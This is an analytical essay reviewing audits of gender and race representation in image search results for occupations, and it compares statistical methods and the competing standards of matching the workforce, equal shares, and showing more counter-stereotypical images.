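Identical searches can return different results because search engines try out different rankings. To measure this, Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2021), in *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI*, had 200 automated browsers search six engines for "artificial intelligence" at the same time. Across the 33 browsers that completed the Google search, the top ten results contained 11 different images, not counting any that had gone offline. The next ten results contained 16 different images, as did the top ten on Bing.

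The researchers merged all the images into one set, which shows more of what people might see. But merging gives an image that appeared in one browser the same weight as an image that appeared in all 33. To measure the share of women, it would be better to calculate it on each page and report the average and the spread.

In *Representativeness and face-ism*, Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022) used 240 automated browsers of two types in three locations, on two days in March 2021, and repeated each search ten times. Location, browser type and date had no significant effect on the results, but wording had a large effect. On Google, women made up about 50% of the people in the images for "person" but about 30% for "intelligent person".

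Repeating the same search many times in one week may measure a fairly small source of variation. Repeats also add less information than you might expect from their number. Ulloa and colleagues retrieved 30,043 images, but only about 4,000 were distinct. They removed duplicates within each combination of place, browser and day, but counted an image again each time it appeared in another combination, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

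Results can change much more over a year. Singh and colleagues found 31% women in Bing's images for "computer programmer" in summer 2018 and 48% in summer 2019, while the BLS figure they used stayed at 21.2%, so the gap grew from 10 points to 27. With a fixed labelling budget, an auditor would probably learn more from searching once a month with three different phrases than from searching a hundred times in a day.

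### Resampling the jobs

Claims about search results in general, such as "images underrepresent women at work", depend on which jobs are in the audit. The bootstrap, which resamples the jobs, estimates how much the average gap would vary with the choice of jobs. Starting with 45 jobs, the auditor draws 45 at random from the list, allowing repeats, so some jobs appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor calculates the average gap for this new list and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages form a 95% confidence interval.

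In a small audit, a single occupation can change the average gap a lot. Singh and colleagues studied only four jobs, and leaving out librarians would reduce Wikipedia's average shortfall from 24.1 points to 14.0.

Kay's interval of 38.9% to 48.2% addresses much the same question, because the regression treats each job as one observation. The interval is for the average of evenly split jobs, and individual jobs vary far more. Dividing 0.26, the size of *a*, by 2.68, the size of the reported t statistic, gives a standard error of 0.097. Multiplying that by the square root of 45, the number of jobs, gives a typical distance between a job and the curve of about 0.65 in log-odds. Roughly two thirds of evenly split jobs would therefore have between 29% and 60% women in their image results.

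Kay's results for single jobs are consistent with this. Authors (25% women in the images) fall just below that range, and telemarketers (64%) just above it. An auditor can be fairly sure that image results for evenly split jobs show too few women on average, but still have little idea what the results for the next such job will show. The Swiss election audit, *Campaigning through the lens of Google*, found a similar contrast between a steady average and a standard deviation across searches of about 13 points in each wave.

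Resampling can't correct for how researchers chose the jobs. Gleason and colleagues point out that research on image search relies mainly on searches researchers picked by hand. An interval based on Kay's 45 jobs can't account for "hairdresser" or the other jobs the team dropped.

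## Comparing audits made in different years

Celis and Keswani found that Google's image results for jobs became noticeably more balanced between 2013 and December 2019. Across 96 jobs, the share of women rose from 37% to 45%, and the share of anti-stereotypical images rose from 21% to 30%. Metaxa and colleagues, in *An Image of Society*, saw "little improvement" over roughly the same period. They estimated that a job whose workforce was 50% women in 2020 had 42% women in its images, compared with Kay's estimate of 43.5% for 2013.

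The two teams disagree partly because they calculated different statistics. But judging from their numbers, they also seem to disagree more about 2013 than about 2019 and 2020.

### Metaxa's audit

Metaxa and colleagues repeated Kay's study and extended it to race. They searched Google Images for common occupations and compared the gender and race of the people shown with the 2020 US workforce. They also compared their gender results with Kay's data. In *Danaë Metaxa* (2021), a profile from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, Metaxa gives pilots, engineers and nurses as examples of these occupations.

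For race, they estimated that when people of colour are 22% of the workers in a job, which is also their share of the US workforce, they make up 16% of the images. The 22% must leave out most Hispanic workers, whom the BLS records as White. In the 2025 BLS table, Black and Asian workers add up to 20.2%, and smaller groups add a little more. Including all Hispanic workers would bring the total to nearly 40%.

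If the image labels included people who look Latino among people of colour, that category was broader than in the reference, and the gap would be larger than six points if both used the same definition. If the labels included them among White people, the gap remains six points, but we can learn almost nothing from it about Latino workers.

Gleason and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that White people are even more overrepresented than men. Whether that is true depends on the statistic:

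| | Images | Workforce | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 58% | 50% | 8 points | 1.38 |
| White people | 84% | 78% | 6 points | 1.48 |

### How an average can rise while the estimate at 50% stays put

Kay's and Metaxa's figures describe a job with equal numbers of men and women. Celis and Keswani's 37% and 45% describe all 96 jobs together, including those where nearly everyone is a man. Here is an invented example with six jobs: four with 10% women, one with 50% and one with 90%. The image shares follow Kay's stereotyped model with the same value of *a* in both years (−0.26), but the slope falls from 5.5 to 3, so the results become less stereotyped:

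| Women in the job | Number of jobs | Images, first audit | Images, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 8% | 19% |
| 50% | 1 | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| 90% | 1 | 87% | 72% |
| Average of the six jobs | | 27% | 32% |

The average rises by five points, but a regression like Kay's gives exactly 43.5% in both years, so one auditor could honestly report progress while another reports none. The average rises only because the list has more male-dominated jobs than female-dominated ones. With equal numbers of each, the gain in the male-dominated jobs and the loss in the female-dominated job would nearly cancel out.

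### What changed in the real data

Celis and Keswani's figures can show whether this happened in their data. Let *x* be the average share of women in the images for the 52 jobs where most workers are men and *y* the average share for the 44 where most are women. If both published figures are averages over jobs, then for 2019:

$$\frac{52x + 44y}{96} = 0.45 \qquad \frac{52x + 44(1-y)}{96} = 0.30$$

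The left equation is the share of women. The right one is the anti-stereotypical share, which counts women in male jobs and men in female jobs. Solving the pair for each year gives:

| Women in the images | 2013 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs where most workers are men | 11% | 27% |
| Jobs where most workers are women | 67% | 66% |

Rounding could change each of these figures by about a point. The whole rise came from male-dominated jobs, where the share of women more than doubled.

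Unlike in the invented example, though, the share of women in images of the female jobs didn't fall to offset the rise in the male jobs. A regression on these 96 jobs would therefore have shown an improvement for evenly split jobs too. As a rough estimate, if women average 20% of workers in the male jobs and 80% in the female ones, the images halfway between the two groups on the log-odds scale would show about 34% women in 2013 and 46% in 2019. Other plausible workforce averages change the 2013 figure by about three points.

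The 46% is not far from Metaxa's 42%. But the 34% is well below Kay's 43.5%, and below the bottom of Kay's confidence interval (38.9%), although both describe Google's results in 2013. The choice of statistic therefore can't fully explain why the two accounts differ. Much of the improvement Celis and Keswani report comes from their starting point, which is lower than Kay and colleagues'.

### Why the 2013 figures differ

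Kay and colleagues' estimate comes from 45 jobs, after 51 others were dropped. The 2013 average that Celis and Keswani use covers all 96. That average may also come from a different set of images, since Celis and Keswani's description of the older data doesn't match Kay and colleagues' paper.

The annotators' instructions also changed. Kay's annotators recorded which genders an image showed, while Celis and Keswani's picked the gender of the "primary person". Suppose that of 100 images, 50 show only men, 30 only women and 20 both. The share of women is 37.5% if the mixed images are left out, and 40% if annotators have to pick a primary person in each one and pick the woman half the time. It would reach 45% only if they picked the woman three times out of four, and there's no reason to expect that. The new instructions could plausibly add two or three points without any change in the search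 results, but probably not eight.

Metaxa's finding of "little improvement" is also uncertain. If the 42% estimate has about the same margin of error as Kay's, the true change for evenly split jobs could range from a fall of eight points to a rise of five, so a modest improvement is possible.

The best way to settle the question would be to mix saved images from 2013 with new ones and have the same annotators label them all without knowing which year each came from. Any difference between years would then come from the images. The auditor would also need to use the same list of jobs for both years and report both statistics for each.

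### The CEO search

The share of women in image results for "CEO" seems to have changed later than most accounts suggest. Women made up 11% of the images for "CEO" in 2013, and Pew Research Center measured 10% for "chief executive" in 2018. Keswani and Celis write that the top 100 results for CEOs in 2019 showed around 89 men and 11 women.

The 2019 figure is identical to the 2013 one, so it could be the older number with the wrong date. The two counts also add up to 100, although annotators could assign a gender to only 61% of the images across the 96 jobs, so they may be percentages of the labelled images. Still, the 2018 audit is consistent with the 2019 figure. If that figure is right, the CEO results were the same in 2019 as in 2013, while results for the average male-dominated job improved.

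Feng and Shah write that Google shifted the gender mix for "CEO" and some other jobs after Kay's paper attracted attention, and that the CEO search "has been fixed for a long time". The audits above suggest that any such change came after December 2019, which was more than four years after Kay's paper and just over two years before Feng and Shah published theirs in February 2022.

### Changing the wording

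Feng and Shah wanted to know whether search engines had reduced the skew in general or only for the searches that critics had tested. They took ten occupations from Kay's study, including biologist, cook, nurse, police officer and truck driver, and searched for each one with and without "United States" on Google, Baidu, Naver and Yandex. Software labelled the faces. If it detected faces in fewer than half of a search's images, Mechanical Turk workers labelled the images instead.

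Google and Bing both showed a mix of men and women for "CEO" alone. The results for "CEO United States" were almost all men, and those for "CEO UK" were all men. Adding the country also changed the share of women for other jobs, mostly in the first 50 images. Feng and Shah conclude that search engines had fixed individual searches in a "hit-or-miss" way.

The CEO result has another possible explanation. Adding a country name to the search may bring up actual chief executives of large companies, while "CEO" alone brings up stock photos of models in suits. *Fairness in Image Search* cites 30 women among the chief executives of the S&P 500, or 6%. If so, a page of nearly all men would be roughly accurate for that group, and no patch would be needed to explain the difference. But this can't account for the results for cooks or truck drivers, who are rarely famous.

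It's also hard to say that the skew "came back", because nobody recorded results for "CEO United States" in 2013, and the results for that longer search may have been skewed all along.

### Measuring skew at every cutoff

Feng and Shah didn't use the difference in percentage points. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If women are a share *t* of the workforce and a share *p* of the images, it is:

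$$t\,\ln\frac{t}{p} + (1-t)\,\ln\frac{1-t}{1-p}$$

The measure is zero when the two shares match and grows as they move apart. Feng and Shah calculated it for the first image, the first two images and so on, then averaged the results. Images near the top count for more because they appear in nearly every calculation.

Google's results for "CEO United States" scored 0.172, about the same as a page with 8% women at every cutoff would score against a reference of 28%. "Software developer United States" had the highest score of the ten jobs, at 0.189, and "engineer United States" the lowest, at 0.040.

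The low scores are hard to interpret because chance alone produces a score above zero. Feng and Shah built an artificial list of 200 items, half of them women, in random order. The list matched its reference perfectly overall but scored 0.066, because the first few items in a random list are rarely balanced. Engineers, police officers (0.049) and truck drivers (0.056) scored below that, so their results show no sign of skew by this measure. The artificial list is only a rough benchmark for these jobs because their references aren't 50% women.

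The formula also gives infinity when the first images show no women, so users have to replace the zero with a small number, and their choice of number affects the score. The score doesn't show which gender is underrepresented either, so a high score for "nurse" could mean too many women or too few.

### Images compared with text and public opinion

The largest audit, *Online images amplify gender bias*, covers one date, but it compares Google's images with other sources as well as workforce statistics. In August 2020, the researchers used servers in New York to collect the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories from WordNet, a database of English words. The categories include jobs such as "doctor" and general roles such as "neighbour". The faces were labelled by 6,392 people. The findings held when the researchers repeated the searches from Amsterdam, Bangalore, Frankfurt,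 Singapore and Toronto. With images from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, the study covers more than a million images.

To measure gender in text, the researchers used word embeddings, which represent words as points in space, with words from similar contexts close together. They calculated the difference between each category's closeness to words such as "she" and "woman" and its closeness to words such as "he" and "man". They then rescaled the scores so that the most female category got −1 and the most male category got 1. On the image scale, −1 means all women and 1 means all men.

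Across the 2,986 categories with both measures, the average gender score was 0.03 in text from Google News and 0.14 in Google's images. In text, 56% of the categories leaned male, compared with 62% in images. Both male and female categories were more strongly gendered in images than in text.

The stretching makes the comparison less direct, because each word's score depends on the most extreme words on the list. Suppose "aunt" and "uncle" have raw text scores of −0.4 and 0.4, and "surgeon" has 0.1. After stretching, "surgeon" scores 0.25. Without "aunt" and "uncle", if the most extreme raw scores were −0.2 and 0.2, "surgeon" would score 0.5, even though people wrote about surgeons in the same way. The researchers report that their results hold with other ways of scaling the text, which answers much of this objection. The comparison between images and the workforce avoids this problem because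 both are shares of people.

In a survey of public opinion, 2,500 people used a slider to rate which gender they most expected in each category. Images were 0.025 more male than these ratings, and text was 0.084 less male. Images exaggerate the male share compared with all the other sources, but they are closer than text to what people expect.

The text came from a 2013 news collection, the images from 2020 and the workforce figures from 2019. Repeating the analysis with news from 2021 to 2023 gave similar results, so the different dates probably don't explain the gap between text and images.

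This audit found 42.5% women in images for 685 jobs, compared with 40% in the Pew audit two years earlier and 45% in Celis and Keswani's. The three audits cover 2018 to 2020 and used different job lists and labelling methods, but their results are within five points of one another. These differences are about as large as the changes over time that the audits are meant to detect.

### Age and gender

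In their 2025 paper, Guilbeault and colleagues asked whether women in online images also look younger than men. For Google, they reused images that human coders had classified for the earlier study, so this part of the paper analyzes old search results.

Annotators placed each face in an age band such as 25–34 or 35–54. In searches that didn't name a gender, women were on average 0.37 of a band younger than men. This gap doesn't convert directly into years because the bands differ in width. A separate collection of Google images of celebrities, whose birth dates are public, shows a gap of 5.35 years, so annotators misjudging women's ages can't fully explain the difference, at least for celebrities.

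The workforce comparison is harder because US statistics don't give age by gender for each occupation. Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 categories to census occupations and compared whole industries instead. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but in Google's images the men looked older than the women.

Comparing industries can mislead if men and women in the same industry do different jobs. Here is an invented industry with two jobs, in which men are two years older than women in each job:

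| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | 90 workers, average age 49 | 10 workers, average age 51 |
| Job B | 10 workers, average age 29 | 90 workers, average age 31 |
| Whole industry | 47 | 33 |
| Images with equal numbers of men and women for each job | 39 | 41 |

Women in the industry are on average 14 years older than men, because most of them work in the job that has older workers. If search results showed everyone at the correct age but included equal numbers of men and women for each job, the men would look older on average.

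Guilbeault and colleagues report that, over the past decade, the share of women in an occupation has not correlated with the median age of its workers, which makes this less likely. But that result covers the whole economy, and a correlation could still exist within a single industry. The finding that women look younger in the images is therefore much more certain than the size of the distortion.

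Men looked older than women more often in higher-status jobs, but the correlation was only 0.08, so status accounts for less than 1% of the variation between jobs.

### What Google has said

Google's public explanations have varied. In 2016, people noticed that a search for "three black teenagers" returned police mug shots, while "three white teenagers" returned cheerful young people with sports equipment. Google replied that its results reflect what is online and how often it appears, according to *Fairness in Image Search*. In 2022, the University of Washington reported that Google "has claimed to have fixed this issue" in results for jobs.

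It is hard to claim both that search results only mirror the web and that Google fixed them, because results no longer simply mirror the web if Google adjusted the rankings. Outside audits can't easily distinguish a change in Google's rankings from a change in the web's pictures. Feng and Shah found that the plain CEO search looked balanced on both Google and Bing. The two companies might have made the same adjustment, or both might have indexed the same newer photos. The pictures in *Online images amplify gender bias* came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock photo sites, so any change in the web's pictures would have to involve more than the photo agencies.

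Google has used the Monk Skin Tone scale since 2022, but no published audit shows whether this changed its image results for occupations. Comparing Celis and Keswani's skin tone labels from 2019 with Gleason and colleagues' from 2022 wouldn't show this, because the two audits used different scales, annotators and searches. To measure the effect, someone would have to repeat the searches from an audit done before 2022, then label both the saved images and the new ones on the Monk scale.

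### How old the newest numbers are

The publication date of an audit can be years later than its data:

| Images collected | Audit | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | Kay and colleagues | 45 jobs |
| 2018 | Pew Research Center | 105 jobs |
| December 2019 | Celis and Keswani | 96 jobs |
| August 2020 | *Online images amplify gender bias* | 3,495 categories |
| June 2021 | *Fairness in Image Search* | Top ten results for "nurse" and "computer programmer" |
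| No later than February 2022 | Feng and Shah | 10 jobs |
| August 2022 | Gleason and colleagues | 220 everyday searches |

No audit of occupation searches appears to use images from 2025 or 2026. Balestri's February 2026 review cites image search studies only up to 2024. As of December 2026, the newest figures for a set of job searches are nearly five years old and cover ten jobs. The newest figures on skin tone by job are seven years old.

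*Finding the white male* (2024) audited Google image searches for members of national parliaments and found fewer women than men for both upper and lower chambers. Politicians are a useful test case because every member's gender is on record, so the reference figures have no sampling error. But the result doesn't compare women's share of the images with their share of the seats, so on its own it doesn't show whether the images underrepresent women.

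*Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) applied the same kind of regression against BLS figures to fictional workers described by four language models. It covers 41 occupations, chosen to match earlier audits, but the BLS had since retired some of the old categories, so the researchers had to rename or replace them. Anyone who repeats Kay's audit now will face the same problem and will have to limit the comparison with 2013 to jobs whose categories still exist.

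## Choosing the standard a result should meet

An auditor can measure the difference between women's share of the images and their share of the workforce, but calling that difference a bias also requires a view about what the results should look like. Gleason and colleagues use a definition from Friedman and Nissenbaum, who call a computer system biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people. To judge whether a page of images is unfair, the auditor has to choose a baseline and justify it.

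Singh and colleagues scored the same images against two baselines, the share of women in the workforce and an even gender split. Women were 57.5% of the people in the New York Times's images for "nurse" and 89.3% of actual nurses. The newspaper therefore showed 32 points too few women by the workforce baseline, but came within eight points of an even split. Across the four jobs in the study, Twitter's images were closest to the workforce on average but scored worst for moving toward balance.

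Kay and colleagues described three ways to design the results for a job search, which were to exaggerate the stereotype, match the workforce, or show men and women about equally. They listed advantages and drawbacks of each and endorsed none. Few people would defend exaggeration as a goal, although viewers seem to like it. Some people do defend a different option, which is to deliberately show more people who break the stereotype. For a job in which 5% of workers are women, the three defended standards give these verdicts:

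| Women on the page | Match the workforce | Equal shares | More women than in the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 points too few | 50 points too few | Fails |
| 5% | Passes | 45 points too few | Fails |
| 20% | 15 points too many | 30 points too few | Passes |
| 50% | 45 points too many | Passes | Passes |
| 80% | 75 points too many | 30 points too many | Passes |

No page passes all three.

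### Matching the workforce

The argument for matching has three premises:

1. People who look at pictures for a job title learn something about who does the job.
2. What they learn should be accurate.
3. Official statistics describe who does the job.

Kay and colleagues tested the first premise on US workers from Mechanical Turk. They asked what percentage of people in a job are women, waited two weeks, showed each person a page of pictures with a manipulated gender mix, and immediately asked again. With all three shares written as fractions, their regression predicts the second answer like this:

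$$\text{second answer} = 0.074 + 0.803 \times \text{first answer} + 0.070 \times \text{women's share of the page}$$

For someone who first said 5%, the formula predicts a second answer of 11.4% after a page showing only men and 14.9% after an evenly split page. Both are above 5% because people who give an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one the second time, whatever they have seen in between. The effect of the page is the difference between the two predictions, 3.5 points. Given the margin of error, the weight on the page could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.12.

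So the first premise is true, but the effect is small. People also started out well informed, since the BLS figures explained about 72% of the variation in their first answers.

The third premise is weak for small occupations and for vague titles such as "cleaner", where the reference is uncertain. But the most serious objection is to the second premise. Accurate workforce figures can still be the result of exclusion. Suppose a trade kept women out until a generation ago, and women are now 40% of its recruits but only 20% of its workers. A girl who searches for the trade and sees 20% women is seeing a share that largely reflects hiring decisions made by people who have since retired.

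Someone who favours matching can reply that the auditor should use the recruits as the reference instead. This works if employers have stopped excluding women. If they still turn women away, the recruits are skewed too, and a results page that matches them makes the effect of that exclusion look like a normal feature of the job.

A second reply is that an accurate page lets people see the problem, while a page with 50% women could lead them to think it has gone away. That is a fair point about a chart of employment figures, but it is weaker for a page of photos. The photos don't show why there are fewer women, so a viewer could just as easily conclude that women don't want the job.

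Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, argue that an unequal society produces skewed search results, which then influence decisions that keep it unequal. To test the first half of this cycle, they searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each of 37 countries. Countries with more gender inequality on a World Economic Forum index had a higher share of men in the results (standardised coefficient 0.47). The pattern held three months later in 52 countries (0.50).

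This evidence doesn't count against matching, though. Women are about half of all people, so a search for "person" that returns 90% men, as it did in Hungary and Turkey, fails both the matching standard and the equal-shares standard. The two standards require different results only for groups with unequal numbers of men and women, and the study included no searches for such groups.

The standard is also hard to apply to the job that is 95% men. If a search engine drew 15 images at random from a pool that matched the workforce, 46% of its result pages would show no women. A company could meet the standard on average while many searchers saw only men, so an auditor would have to check a hundred images or more to test whether it did.

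### Showing men and women equally

Celis and Keswani aimed for balanced results. The argument for balance is that someone who searches for "engineer" hasn't asked for a man, and that people infer from pictures of a job who is welcome in it. If so, neither gender should dominate the page, whatever the gender split of the current workforce.

*An Image of Society* provides evidence for the premise about feeling welcome. Metaxa and colleagues showed people search results with different proportions of women and people of colour and asked for their impressions of the occupation. According to Gleason and colleagues, the proportions affected viewers' interest in the job, how inclusive they thought it was, and whether they expected to feel valued there. *An Image of Society* found that the viewer's own race and gender also made a difference, so an average over all viewers could hide a larger effect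 on the people the standard is supposed to help.

Vlasceanu and Amodio tested whether image search results affect hiring choices. They showed 130 US participants mock Google results for four trades that few Americans know: chandler, draper, peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). The results showed 90% men for some trades and equal numbers of men and women for others. For each trade, participants then saw photos of a male and a female applicant and chose which one to hire.

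Participants chose the woman about 39% of the time after seeing pages with 90% men, judging from the published test statistics, and about 64% of the time after seeing evenly split pages. That is a large difference for a single page to make. But the participants had no other information about the trade and apparently none about the applicants' qualifications, so the pictures influenced them more than they would in a real decision. Kay's participants, who were judging familiar jobs, gave far more weight to what they already believed.

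The 64% is also odd, because an even page would lead to about 50% if people copied the mix they had seen. Perhaps some participants guessed what the study was about, because they had answered the same questions about gender before and after seeing the pictures.

Showing equal shares of men and women misrepresents jobs where one gender predominates. If 95% of the people in a job are men, a page with equal shares shows ten times the real share of women. Kay's regression suggests that this does little to mislead viewers, because raising the share of women on the page from 5% to 50% would raise viewers' estimates of women's share of the job by only about three points.

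But the same number limits the benefit. If a balanced page hardly misleads anyone, it can't greatly change what people believe about who does the job. The argument for equal shares therefore has to rest on whether viewers feel welcome, which can change even if their estimate of the workforce doesn't. A girl may know that most engineers are men and still be encouraged by seeing women in the pictures. Metaxa's results suggest this, and it seems to me the best reason for the standard.

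Another objection is that people like balanced results less. Kay and colleagues showed participants pages of eight images and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the images fitted the job. People preferred pages with more of the job's majority gender. For a job with 5% women, the published coefficients imply that raising the share of women on the page from 5% to 50% lowers the odds of a higher rating by about 59%. Cutting the share from 5% to zero raises them by only 10%. So even a company that cared only about ratings would gain little by exaggerating the stereotype in such a job.

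Ratings are a doubtful guide because people judged the pages against the picture of the job they already had. Gleason and colleagues cite research in which viewers with strongly discriminatory views had the strongest preference for stereotypical results. Kay and colleagues suggested that ratings might recover as people got used to more equal results, but they didn't test this.

For a job shaped by past exclusion, the equal-shares standard avoids the problem with matching because it doesn't depend on who was hired in the past. But if employers still exclude women, a balanced page makes the job look more open than it is.

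### Showing more people who break the stereotype

Duke-Williams (2015), in *How well do Google image results represent reality*, quotes the scientist Athene Donald, who asked readers to imagine a 12-year-old girl trying to learn what professional life is like. If she searches for "professor" and sees only elderly white men and cartoons of men, she may decide that the job isn't for people like her. On this view, pictures that contradict the stereotype matter most, so a search engine should show more of them than would match the makeup of the workforce.

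The argument assumes that seeing people who break a stereotype weakens it. Singh and colleagues cite several media studies in support. Vlasceanu and Amodio also found that pages with a majority of women had a larger effect than balanced ones. In a study with 137 participants, pages with 70% women made people more likely to think of the typical worker as a woman, and pages with 90% men had the opposite effect. In another, with 128 participants, the difference in hiring choices between people shown the same two kinds of page was larger than in the first experiment (a coefficient of 0.33, compared with 0.24).

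The main problem with the standard is that "more" has no upper limit, as the last row of the table shows. In these results, participants who saw mostly women came to expect a woman, so a large enough majority seems to replace one stereotype with another.

A defender can set a limit by giving credit for pictures only until the page reaches an even split. The score Singh and colleagues used for moves toward balance comes close to this, although it doesn't deduct points for going past that point. But the standard is then a compromise between matching and equality, and someone still has to decide where between the two a page should fall.

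Counting the people who break the stereotype also doesn't measure how the pictures portray them. Kay and colleagues had at least three people rate each of the top eight male and top eight female images for each job. Raters judged images more professional, competent and trustworthy when the person's gender was common in the job, and more inappropriate when it was rare. The researchers couldn't tell whether the pictures were worse or the raters were prejudiced, and both are plausible. If a search for "construction worker" returned 30% women and most of them were models in hot pants, it would pass the test but wouldn't help Donald's 12-year-old. Counting only pictures that show someone plausibly doing the job would fix this, but it brings back the risk that gender will influence annotators' judgement.

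Choosing a standard also means deciding which stereotypes count. Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues, most of them at Google, object in *Generalized People Diversity* (2024) that methods for diversifying gender and skin tone depend on the designers' own view of which kinds of diversity matter. For example, a page of results for "bride" could be balanced by skin tone but never show a woman in a wheelchair.

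Their alternative starts with a model that links images to text. They use phrases such as "Buddhist doctor" to find the part of the model that represents differences between people, then adjust that part using people's judgements of which of three pictures is most different. A standard ranking method then picks pictures that are relevant but differ widely by this measure. Designers still have some influence, because 18 experts drew up the initial list of attributes, which included disability, age and religion. But nobody has to label each picture or decide how much each attribute should count. The drawback for an audit is that "more diverse according to human judgements" doesn't set a percentage to check for any one group.

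### One picture for a slide

A person making a slide about welders needs one picture. A single picture can't match the makeup of a workforce or be balanced, so those standards apply only to the set of pictures a search offers and to the pictures that many such people choose.

Kay and colleagues asked participants to pick one of the eight images for a business presentation. Participants were more likely to pick images of the gender that was more common in the job, even after the researchers controlled for ratings such as professionalism and competence. For a job that is 95% men, the published coefficients imply that each picture of a man has about a 14% chance of being picked and each picture of a woman about 8%, if the pictures are otherwise average.

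The mix of the page still makes a big difference to the slides:

| Women among the eight pictures | Slides that would show a woman |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 8% |
| 4 | about 37% |

These figures are rough, since the model wasn't built for this and the coefficients are uncertain. But they suggest that the mix on a page carries over almost fully to the slides, while only about 7% of it carries over to viewers' estimates. People who see the slides didn't run the search and don't know that it offered other pictures. For a company worried about its effect on the public, the pictures searchers copy may therefore matter more than what searchers believe.

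An evenly split page has little downside for the slide-maker, who still has four men to choose from, and four women if they want to show one. A page that matches a workforce with 5% women has plenty of men and often no women. The slide-maker could search for "female welder" instead, but would have to think of doing so. Gleason and colleagues' data on Black users suggest that the people who most often have to add such words are those the plain search leaves out.

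Based on the coefficient for competence, a picture of a woman rated about 1.4 standard deviations more competent than a picture of a man would be equally likely to be picked for this job. This supports Kay's suggestion that a company changing the gender mix should also change which pictures of the minority gender it shows.

### Searching for pictures instead of text

The experiments above used mock pages, but in *Online images amplify gender bias*, people searched the real Google. The study recruited 450 US adults, chosen to be nationally representative, and 423 completed the task. One group found and uploaded pictures of jobs from Google Images, another found written descriptions of jobs on Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with a job, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).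 Each person rated 22 jobs from a list of 54.

On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the maximum), the image group's associations were on average 0.06 stronger than those of both the text group and the control group. The text and control groups differed by only 0.001. The pictures people uploaded were more gendered than the texts by 0.42, because a text can describe a job without mentioning anyone's gender. Among people whose upload did show a gender, the image group's associations were still stronger (0.41 against 0.35).

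This result is of limited use for choosing a standard. People who looked up "model" rated the job −0.62 after finding pictures and −0.32 after finding text. The stereotype was stronger after pictures, but not necessarily less accurate if most models are women. Someone who favours equal shares can object to any strengthening, but someone who favours matching the workforce would need to know whether the ratings had moved further from it, which a stronger association doesn't show. The experiment also compared pictures with text, not one gender mix with another, so it can't show that a balanced page would have weakened the associations.

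Participants also took an implicit association test, which measured how quickly they paired words linking men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed more bias than the control group, but its difference from the text group was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Three days later, only the image group still differed significantly from the control group. In an article from Stanford (2024), Guilbeault, one of the researchers, says of the effect, "It's not a flash in the pan." The paper more cautiously calls the implicit results "suggestive", notes the debate about how reliable such tests are, and reports that these scores varied more between its two experiments than the ratings did. The evidence for a lasting effect therefore comes from the weaker of the two measures, which tested associations with school subjects instead of the jobs that people had looked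 up.

### From one session to years of searching

None of these experiments followed anyone for longer than a few weeks, and they measured effects right after people saw the pictures or, in one case, three days later. Small effects could add up or fade. If each page of results moved people's estimates 7% of the way toward what it showed and nothing wore off, ten pages would move them about halfway. If each effect disappeared before the next search, ten pages would have no more effect than one. Kay and colleagues cite cultivation theory as a reason to expect the effects to build up, but that theory concerns television, which people watch for hours a day.

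Most people rarely search for pictures of a job. Participants in Gleason and colleagues' study averaged about 2.3 open-ended searches for people, on any subject, over up to five months, and more than half made none. The average excludes searches on phones and those the researchers filtered out. Even so, at that rate an ordinary person would need many years to see ten pages of pictures for job titles. Children doing school projects, and people who choose pictures for textbooks and news sites, may search much more often.

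People also see workers in films, in advertisements and at their own workplace. An experiment that changes one page of search results can show that pictures affect a person's view of a job, but not how much of that view comes from search engines.

Some of the findings have held up in repeat studies. Metaxa and colleagues replicated the shift of about 7% in estimates, according to Gleason and colleagues. *Online images amplify gender bias* repeated an earlier experiment by the same team with a nearly identical design. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) added another preregistered experiment, but it studied age and gender in combination, so it extends the earlier work rather than repeating it. An independent team could learn more by repeating the hiring study with familiar jobs and applicants who have CVs, because its task was the most artificial and produced the largest effect.

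### What each standard needs from the data

To test for equal shares, an auditor needs only good image labels. The auditor doesn't have to find the right BLS category or worry about survey error, and can keep jobs with fewer than 50,000 workers in the audit. The result for a page also changes only when the page changes. Under matching, updating the reference can change the result for the same page from too many women to too few, as in the dental technician example.

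Labelling errors can lead an auditor to report a shortage of women that doesn't exist. With the error rates of the classifier that Pew used, a page split evenly between women and men would measure as 46.5% women.

Equality is simple for two genders but not for skin tone, because the line between light and dark skin is arbitrary. Celis and Keswani count Fitzpatrick types 4 to 6 as dark, so those types would have to fill half the page. If the line were one type darker, types 5 and 6 alone would have to fill half. Equal shares for all six types would give types 5 and 6 a third. The same problem arises for gender when an auditor adds a non-binary category, since few people would want a third of every page to show non-binary people.

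Matching results to the workforce requires an accurate workforce share for the right occupation, country and year, so any error in that share can make the audit's conclusion wrong. No such share exists for skin tone. Showing more people who break the stereotype requires less data, because the auditor often needs to know only which gender is in the minority, and a survey error of ten points won't change that for plumbers or nurses. The same error can change it for nearly even jobs such as scientist, where viewers may still hold a stereotype that the figures don't identify.

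Celis and Keswani showed that a company could pursue balance without labelling anyone. Their method uses a set of 8 to 25 visibly varied pictures and scores each search result for how well it fits the search and how closely it resembles each picture in the set. For each picture, it chooses the results with the best combined score. This raised the average share of anti-stereotypical images from about 30% to 45%, with little loss of relevance.

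The method barely changed the results for skin tone, raising the share of dark-skinned people from 16% to 17%. Celis and Keswani suggest that there were too few pictures of dark-skinned people to choose from. A company can only rank the pictures that exist, whichever standard it adopts. Giving more weight to variety raised the share further, but the pictures then fitted the searches less well.
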